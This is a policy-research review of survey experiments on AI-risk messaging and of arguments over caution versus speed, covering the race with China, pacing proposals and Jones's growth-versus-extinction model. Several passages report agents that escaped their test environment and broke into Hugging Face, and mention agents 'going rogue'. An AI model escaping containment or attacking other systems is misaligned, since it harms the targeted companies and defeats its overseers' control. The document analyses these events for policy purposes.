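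Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms.

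| How present harms were rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
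| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, about three or four of the 69 tests would still have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted p-values correct for this.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. This fall is the best evidence for distraction in the data, but it did not recur. The p-value published for the third experiment implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.2 points remains possible there, while a fall of 0.42 is very unlikely.

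The two impact results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The difference may come from the experiments' designs, because participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might also rate job losses as less significant by comparison, while still caring about them just as much.

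The distraction claim is therefore probably wrong about ordinary people's concern, at least in the minutes after reading, since Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up. Their headlines also didn't compete for space the way headlines on a front page do. An editor who drops a story about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction may leave readers less informed about bias, even if the extinction story doesn't make them less concerned about it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

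In the same press release, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants did rate present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of existential and present harms about equally, which is strange if they were imagining human extinction. Many may have given nearly everything a high score, or ignored the instruction to suppose that the outcome had happened.

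Rethink Priorities reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In its Pulse survey of early 2025, about 2,800 people rated their agreement with several statements from −3 to +3. Half saw a statement of concern about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and lost privacy. The other half saw a version that put those problems ahead of more speculative harms. Average agreement was 1.4 with the first version and 1.0 with the second. A statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and one in favour of accelerating AI averaged −0.3.

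Some people who worry about bias were evidently unwilling to agree with a statement that also dismissed larger dangers, though a longer statement also gives people more to disagree with. Respondents who agreed with one statement about risk tended to agree with the others, even one that played down severe dangers. A habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content could produce that pattern, but the same people should then have been more likely to agree with acceleration, and they were less likely to. Rethink Priorities suspects that most people have a general tendency to be concerned about AI and do not share the rivalry between campaigners who focus on ethics and those who focus on extinction. The correlations compare people at a single point in time, and average agreement had hardly changed since 2024, so they are not evidence that the two concerns have grown together.

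### Belief, priority and action

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it would be a mistake for campaigners to lead with extinction, even if reading about it raises one concern without lowering others. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

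Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The average respondent therefore saw each of the 18 messages about three times. A message's score rises when people pick it as best and falls when they pick it as worst. Making people choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where respondents give everything high marks.

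Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second worst theme in most groups but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the worst "across all demographics".

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and one bad message can pull down the average. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. The existential risk messages could have had a similar problem.

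The method also only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how persuasive any of them is. There was no control group that read nothing, and nobody had to sign or send anything. The team's own focus groups give a reason to doubt the top theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

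Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with the message test because believing in a risk, ranking it first and acting on it are different outcomes. Suppose a woman rates AI's capability to cause mass unemployment at 4 out of 5 and its capability to cause extinction at 2. After reading five headlines about extinction, she raises her extinction rating to 2.3 and leaves her unemployment rating unchanged. Hoes and Gilardi would record a stronger belief in extinction risk and no distraction from unemployment. If Trippenbach and colleagues then asked her which message was more likely to get her to sign a petition, she would still choose the one about jobs, but that wouldn't show whether she would sign. Most voters who told Jain in 2026 that AI was likely to cause extinction ranked other issues higher.

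Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things unconnected to their own lives. The team acknowledges having no direct evidence that any of these applies to messages about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a simple version of the first reason, because participants came to believe more strongly in the danger, which should not have happened if they were rejecting reminders of death. People could still defend themselves by accepting the message but avoiding action.

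A campaign about jobs or children may win laws that do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help to control more dangerous systems. But they accept that such a campaign might produce only age limits on chatbots. Their survey did not test whether public anger would lead to the broader rules.

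### A longer argument and a real example

Short arguments often have little effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) found that 58 percent of Americans supported developing AI when they read no argument. Support was 59 percent after a sentence about AI solving the world's problems and 55 percent after one warning that it could end humanity. In a 2023 YouGov experiment, arguments for and against a six-month pause moved support by at most three points. People might respond more to an argument they hear in full.

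*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

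The survey asked people to choose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The average rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, and by three points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

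The study had no comparison group, and its audience had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker expected it. Soares also advocates the conclusion that his audience moved towards. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when newcomers who had just learned how much there was to know might have rated their own lower than they would have beforehand. They conducted the second survey the same evening, so the six-point change is an immediate reaction.

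The larger shift among newcomers is plausible, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. This would encourage campaigners, since most of the public is closer to the newcomers than to the experts. But newcomers who attend a Harvard lecture on extinction and start at around 50 percent are unlike most people who have never thought about extinction.

The break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a real example to use. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

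The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

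The change fits Trippenbach and colleagues' point that people respond to concrete events, but it suggests a different lesson for campaigners. An extinction message may do badly because it lacks an example, rather than because people refuse to think about extinction. However, Engagious did not publish sample sizes or scores, and it also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either change could have helped, as could news coverage between the rounds, although coverage is a less likely explanation if most participants hadn't heard of the attack.

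People may not need to believe in catastrophe to support safety rules. In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included government testing, incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives were more willing to accept these specific measures than "more regulation" in general.

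### From a single harm to a halt

Messages about one misuse of AI can change what people want done about AI in general. The second study in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) involved 1,985 Americans between 19 and 21 June 2024. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters. Two others read about campaigns using it to run their operations or to reach voters, and a control group read nothing. All four groups then rated a statement that the development, training and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately and be illegal "for the time being".

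Support for the halt was 29 percent in the control group and 38 percent among those who had read about deception. With 497 people in each group, the margin of error on the nine-point difference is about six points, so the true effect is probably between three and 15 points. The respondents had read nothing about superintelligence or loss of control. The halt would also have covered the use of powerful AI, which goes much further than most proposals to pause the training of new models.

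People who read about deception did not lower their opinion of the political parties. A third study, with 4,451 people, tested this more directly by blaming the deception on candidates from one party or the other. Ratings of the blamed party again barely changed. Support for a halt rose significantly among Democrats, whichever party was blamed. Jungherr and colleagues worry that politicians can deceive voters with AI and face few consequences, while public anger leads to rules that are too restrictive. Whether such rules would be too restrictive depends on how dangerous AI is, which their experiment did not test.

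This is also the best experimental evidence for the spillover that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, since reading about a present, familiar harm made people more willing to restrict powerful AI in general. But a change in survey answers is only the first step towards a law, and most people still did not support the halt.

Environmental messages have had a weaker effect on views about policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist, and the other half that it came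 from a news report. A control group read nothing.

Participants gave their answers on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows how far each message moved the average from the control group's.

| Outcome | Control group | After positive message | After negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

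The negative message moved beliefs more than five times as far as it moved support for regulation. This may be partly because people already favoured regulation (the control group's average was well above zero). People may also want stricter rules for reasons unrelated to electricity. The negative message's effect on support for regulation is also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would have given about 0.054, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. The positive message's effect on support for regulation was even less certain.

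The source of the information made almost no difference. The negative message mentioned only energy and emissions, but it also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. As in the election experiment, people seem to have taken one harm as evidence about AI as a whole.

Participants who read any of the messages also felt less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. The Harvard audience, by contrast, became more confident in their estimates. A short text may have made people aware of how little they knew, while an hour of discussion may have left them feeling they understood the subject. If so, opinions formed from a short text may be easier to change again.

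None of these researchers reports questioning the same people again days or weeks later, and Brodeur and colleagues leave how long their effects last to future research. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found in experiments on other political issues that a message's effect often faded, and that people who saw opposing messages at different times tended to give more weight to the latest one. If opinion on AI behaves similarly, a nine-point rise in support for a halt could disappear within weeks. But Jungherr and colleagues point out that their participants read only a short text. Repeated coverage with pictures and personal stories could have a larger effect than any single message in an experiment.

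### The race with China as a message

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would not slow down too. Researchers could easily test whether this argument changes people's minds by telling a random half of a sample that China would continue and then asking everyone about the same pause. No randomised test of this kind from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published.

Pollsters have included the race to develop AI in one of the answer options. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the institute described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Voters worried about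 China therefore had a reason to choose either option, so the result does not show that they were indifferent to the race.

The December 2025 Fox News poll gave competition with China as the reason for rapid development, but support for the fast option was no higher than in the Axios Harris and Demand Progress polls, which gave no such reason. This suggests that mentioning China doesn't strongly increase support for speed. The evidence is weak because the cautious options also differed between polls, but it is consistent with the CBS News and Gallup findings that many people want both caution and a lead over China.

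In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives were more concerned than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting control of advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men also worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so their concern about China seems to have made them want rules that include China rather than no rules.

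Engagious also tested a script arguing for speed, which promised large gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of its claims and were unconvinced that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an endlessly patient tutor for children. Engagious says the script contained many weak arguments, so participants might respond differently to a better one.

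A proper test of the China argument would need at least three groups of about 1,570 people each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change in support for a pause. One group would read only the proposal, another would also read that China would carry on regardless, and a third would instead read that China would pause too, under an agreement that both countries could verify. Without the third group, a pollster could not tell whether a fall in support meant that people had turned against any pause or only against a pause without China.

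## The argument that caution costs progress

Polls that offer a choice between careful and fast AI development usually find a large majority for care. They rarely test whether a country has to choose. The belief that it does rests on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A single line from caution to progress is enough to rank policies on AI.
2. Safety measures slow development.
3. Slower development forfeits large benefits.
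4. A country that slows down alone hands the lead to a rival.
5. Therefore a country must choose between caution and progress.

Defenders tend to argue for one or two of the premises and take the others as obvious. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen concentrates on the lost benefits. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

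The Trump administration stresses the burden of rules and the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects the administration's early statements. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the White House called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. A month later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

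Rugaber (2026) reports in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump promised on 29 September 2026 to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Trump also predicted "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up Trump's terms for AI companies that day as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

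Even if safety measures are slow, costly and helpful to rivals, the conclusion follows only if caution and progress also lie on a single line, where more of one means less of the other. Without that assumption, a country might find measures that make AI safer while hardly slowing its development. The premise about a race also concerns only a country that slows down alone, so it isn't a reason against countries slowing down together.

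### Whether one line is enough

Two rules can each delay a new model by a month but give different amounts of protection, so policies don't all lie on one line between caution and progress. One rule might require outside experts to test whether the model attacks computers it was told to leave alone, while the other requires a long report that nobody reads. A country that replaced the report with the test would be safer without delaying the model any longer.

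AI is also many technologies, and a measure can slow one while speeding up another. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based a strategy on this point. He called it differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The strategy focuses on the order in which technologies arrive. For example, if companies that make DNA to order learn to screen out dangerous sequences before AI can help an amateur design a virus, that AI will do less harm when it arrives, and the screening doesn't slow the training of any model.

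Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. He also proposes legislating speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. Such limits would mainly restrict automated AI research, and a hospital could still use AI to read scans.

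The best reply is that the most capable models are general. Training that makes a model better at biology may also make it better at breaking into networks, and a company can't easily train one skill without the other. Amodei concedes this when he compares AI to the human mind, which is capable of great good and great ill. So the strategy works better for release than for training, because at release a developer can decide who gets which capability. In 2026, for example, OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials became concerned about its capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

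Caution and progress also trade off once a country has adopted every rule that adds a lot of protection for little delay. It can then become safer only by giving up some speed, so a single line from caution to progress fairly describes its remaining choices. Nobody has shown that the United States is near that point, and in 2026 it relies mainly on a voluntary accord for frontier AI safety.

People, like policies, don't fit well on a line between caution and progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied to Andreessen that he was a techno-optimist too and had founded two AI companies. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus argues that optimism about a technology means working on its risks to achieve good outcomes. Many people take a similar position when they tell pollsters they want both safety rules and an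 American lead in AI.

### Safety rules, accidents and delay

Government action delayed AI releases at least twice in 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, Fortune reports, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases only partly support the premise that safety measures slow development, because the delays kept finished models from customers for some weeks but didn't stop either company from training the next one.

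Whether rules reduce innovation over many years is harder to establish. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that well-designed regulation often helps, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he relies on is about the environment. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that good environmental rules can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. A more cautious 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

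This evidence suggests that regulation can redirect innovation as well as reduce it. A carmaker facing a limit on exhaust fumes assigns more engineers to clean engines and fewer to fast ones. But the comparison with AI is loose. Regulators can measure exhaust fumes, so the carmaker knows when it has met the limit. There is no accepted measure of whether an advanced AI system will stay under control, so an AI company could spend heavily on compliance without producing anything safer. A limit on the speed of AI development also differs because it restricts the innovation itself rather than a harmful by-product.

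China offers a rough test of whether caution slows AI progress. Its 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to file details of their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Even so, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. The rules evidently didn't stop Chinese companies from narrowing the gap, though they may have slowed them down. The Chinese government had also dropped a plan for blanket licensing before the rules took effect. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks China's leniency may have given its companies a short-term advantage.

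Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, points out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They might still have grown faster without it. Andreessen's preferred example of caution slowing progress is nuclear power. He says Americans could have built a thousand reactors but didn't because hostile ideas "effectively outlawed fission". This is probably the best historical example, although high construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged building.

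Nuclear power also shows how accidents can slow a technology. The meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned voters and governments against it, and Germany closed reactors that had never had a serious accident. Incidents also slowed OpenAI in 2026, on a much smaller scale. Kahn reports that the company paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late September, according to Rugaber, it said it would pause training its latest model as reports of agents going rogue multiplied. A few days later it halted the rollout of a new model. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing this as pacing that includes "sometimes not training a model".

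A defender of the argument could rightly answer that these pauses were themselves caution, and that they slowed OpenAI down as the premise predicts. But it is more useful to compare the time that early precautions take with the time lost by stopping later. Suppose a check on whether agents can escape their test environment adds one week to every training run, and that without the check, one run in ten ends in an escape that halts work for 12 weeks. Escapes would then delay each run by an average of 1.2 weeks, so the check saves time overall if it prevents more than five in six escapes.

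Those numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. They show only that a safety measure can speed up development, which is more likely when accidents are common or halts are long. They also exclude the damage to the companies that the agents attack.

David Sacks, who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, would presumably accept the arithmetic but deny that it calls for regulation. Garekar quotes him telling companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He also noted that they face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. This is a good argument about accidents a company could pay for, but it fails for larger ones. Amodei has warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company cannot pay more than it owns,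 so liability would give it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

Sacks also suspects regulatory capture, meaning rules that established companies seek because newer rivals will struggle to meet them. If he's right, regulation might slow small companies much more than the leading laboratories. That would hold back progress without making AI much safer, since the leading laboratories build the most dangerous systems. Rules that apply only above a high level of capability or computing power avoid much of this problem.

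### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths deserves a serious answer, and Amodei, who wants a slowdown, agrees with much of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people will die because of any delay in developing them.

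About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying its benefits by a year would lead to about six million more deaths, and a six-month delay would lead to three million. People who die during the delay would never receive the benefits, while everyone else would receive them later. A permanent ban would deny them to everyone, so it matters a great deal whether a proposed restriction is temporary.

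The estimate assumes that a year's delay to frontier AI delays every cure by a year. That would be true only if AI were the main limit on how fast cures arrive. A new drug also needs clinical trials, approval and factories. Slowing the largest general models also need not slow the specialised ones that biologists already use. Fortune (2023) asked in its reply to the manifesto whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Broad proposals to slow AI would affect research somewhat, since scientists use general models too, though less than Andreessen implies.

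Fortune also objected that Andreessen ignores the lives AI might end. A year's delay that led to six million more deaths from disease would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points, because six million is 0.07 percent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. Under the very generous assumption that AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.7 points.

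Counting future generations reduces these thresholds to almost nothing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Many people reject that way of counting, and would reasonably object to letting a sick child die for the sake of a distant civilisation. That objection doesn't apply to the smaller calculation, which counts only people alive today.

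The calculation depends on whether the delay makes anyone safer. Amodei thinks a delay would do more for safety now than in 2023. When campaigners called for a pause that year, he writes, he saw no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way, so researchers could learn little about how to prevent such behavior. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

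This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate the reduction, and the same reasoning could justify waiting for even more informative models. He also runs a company that stands to gain if its competitors slow down. His argument is still more useful than a general appeal to caution because it implies a test. A slowdown justifies delaying cures only if researchers use it for safety work that they could not have done earlier or would not otherwise finish in time.

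### The race with China

The case for racing begins with the claim that advanced AI will decide military and economic power. A rival government that gets it first could use it to dominate others and write the rules for everyone. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

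The case has become stronger in one respect. Amodei reported in his September essay that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If so, a lead of a few months could grow, because the leading country would have better models to do its AI research.

Abiri argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the conclusion governments draw that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if the extra speed creates a lasting lead, regulation significantly hinders innovation, and racing without safeguards makes the country more secure. He rejects all three premises. In his view, a lead that disappears within months doesn't justify giving up safety rules, and deregulation increases the risk of cyberattacks and disinformation soon, of bioweapons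 later, and eventually of AI that nobody controls.

Abiri's point about security is his strongest, because a country harmed by its own AI gains little from having built it first. His point about the lead is weaker than it looks. If Chinese companies can close a gap in a year, an American lead isn't worth much, but the US would also lose it quickly by slowing down. His evidence describes models from before AI did much to speed up its own development, so it can't rule out a more durable lead now. His advice that the only way to win is "not to play" leaves open what one country should do if the other keeps racing to build AI.

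Slowing frontier AI development in the United States would also slow Chinese laboratories if they advance mainly by copying American models, but not if they advance mainly through their own research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. These measures could make room for a slowdown by first widening the American lead.

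Trump's own claim that the United States is "leading by a lot" also supports some caution, since a large lead is a reason to think the country could slow down somewhat and stay ahead. If it were nine months ahead and halved its pace for a year while China continued at full speed, it would lose six months and still be three months ahead. A very small lead could disappear even without a slowdown. The race argument is most convincing if the lead is small but about to become decisive.

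Each side's choice still depends on what it expects the other to do. Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), because a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind. Countries may face the same dilemma. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

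| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China slows down (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true of China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. With these payoffs, neither country can rely on the other's promise to slow down unless something enforces it.

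Suppose that racing is dangerous even for the winner, who may lose control of what it builds. If that lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each side prefers to slow down when the other does. Both still prefer to race against a rival that races. Neither has to be forced to slow down any longer, but each needs good evidence that the other is slowing. Much of the dispute over the race is about which of these games the two countries are in. Trump explained his reluctance to cooperate with China by saying that the United States was ahead. That makes sense if winning is safe, but Abiri thinks it isn't.

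The main proposals of 2026 are attempts to supply that evidence. Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has adopted the first step by itself, but a company can't carry out the other two alone, and some forms of cooperation between competitors would need government support to be legal.

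Amodei supports pacing AI development but not halting training. In his November essay, he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore accepts the race premise but denies that it rules out caution. His claim that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead is harder to accept. A pace that preserves every existing lead would suit Anthropic and the United States, but China would have little reason to agree to it. He would have to offer China something more, perhaps lower risk for both countries.

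In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed in July, employees of the leading laboratories state that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to create them. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's argument that society may need "the option to buy time". The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it doesn't call for a change of pace now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says that it demands neither a stop nor a pause.

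Creating the option to slow down would hold back progress less than an actual slowdown. Developing ways to verify what is running in a data centre needn't delay any model, and it would be useful even to a government that hoped never to slow down. Critics could object that governments might use the tools too readily once they had them, or that a weak verification system would let one side cheat. Neither the letter nor Amodei's plan shows that China would agree, and no country has yet verified a slowdown of AI in another.

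The administration has taken small steps away from the idea that caution means losing the AI race. In September it agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not break into other systems, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump presumably does not think these measures will lose the race, since he signed the accord on the same day that he promised never to stifle AI.

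### When a gamble on survival is worth taking

The trade-off between caution and progress is sometimes real. In *The AI Dilemma*, Stanford University economist Charles Jones (2024) considers the case in which AI brings both faster growth and a risk of extinction, and asks under what conditions society should continue the rapid progress of AI or stop it. In a lecture summarised by Markus' Academy (2025), he presented models in which a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker acting for everyone, chooses whether to use AI.

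The basic condition for accepting a single gamble of this kind is short. Let u(c) be the welfare a person gets from a year of life at consumption level c, and let extinction count as zero. AI would raise consumption from c₀ to c₁, with a probability δ of ending humanity. Using it is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × u(c₁) > u(c₀)

which is the same as

δ < 1 − u(c₀) / u(c₁)

The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much better a year of life is when people are rich than it is today. Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by ten, and a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it, so u(c₀) is 6 in units of a year's present consumption. The table gives the highest acceptable risk under three assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level.

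| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Welfare formula | Welfare at ten times today's consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 6 + ln c | 8.3 | 28% |
| Half the last | 6 + 1 − 1/c | 6.9 | 13% |
| A quarter of the last | 6 + (1 − 1/c²)/2 | 6.5 | 8% |

In the first row, welfare grows with the logarithm of consumption, the case that Markus' Academy's summary also mentions, and the acceptable risk is more than one in four. If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much welfare as the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 13 percent. Even unlimited consumption would then raise welfare only to 7 and the acceptable risk only to about 14 percent. The acceptable risk stays low because someone who already has a good life has much to lose and a limited amount to gain from more money.

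The result changes if AI also lengthens lives. Suppose it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 50 years without making them any richer. The acceptable risk would then be 1 − 40/50, or 20 percent, whichever row of the table is right, because in this simple model extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. So the best argument for hurrying is medicine, as Andreessen's focus on preventable deaths suggests, rather than the economic growth that Trump usually emphasises.

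All of these figures leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and including them would greatly lower the acceptable risk. The figures also treat the gamble as a single choice between using AI now at a fixed risk and never using it. Amodei objects to this view, which he compares to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI. Jones's later work seems to allow for that. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a paper on how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk.

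If waiting can lower the risk, the calculation favours caution much more often. In the middle row of the table, a person with 40 years left to live would gain 40 × 6.9, or 276, units of welfare from using AI now if humanity survived. Waiting a year would reduce that by 0.9 units, about a third of one percent, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about a third of a percentage point. In the first row, where extra consumption keeps more of its value, the threshold is about 0.7 percentage points. These figures overstate the loss from waiting, since no AI would multiply everyone's consumption by ten overnight.

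*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, which extends Jones's model, reported in August 2025 that correcting an error in its code made a pause optimal under some assumptions. A planner may therefore want to delay using AI rather than use it at once or stop it for good.

However, a planner acts for the whole world. If the United States waits and China doesn't, the chance of extinction may hardly change, and Americans would bear part of the harm from delay for very little extra safety. The thresholds are low enough that a delay that reduced the risk would usually be worthwhile, so the hard part is finding one that would.

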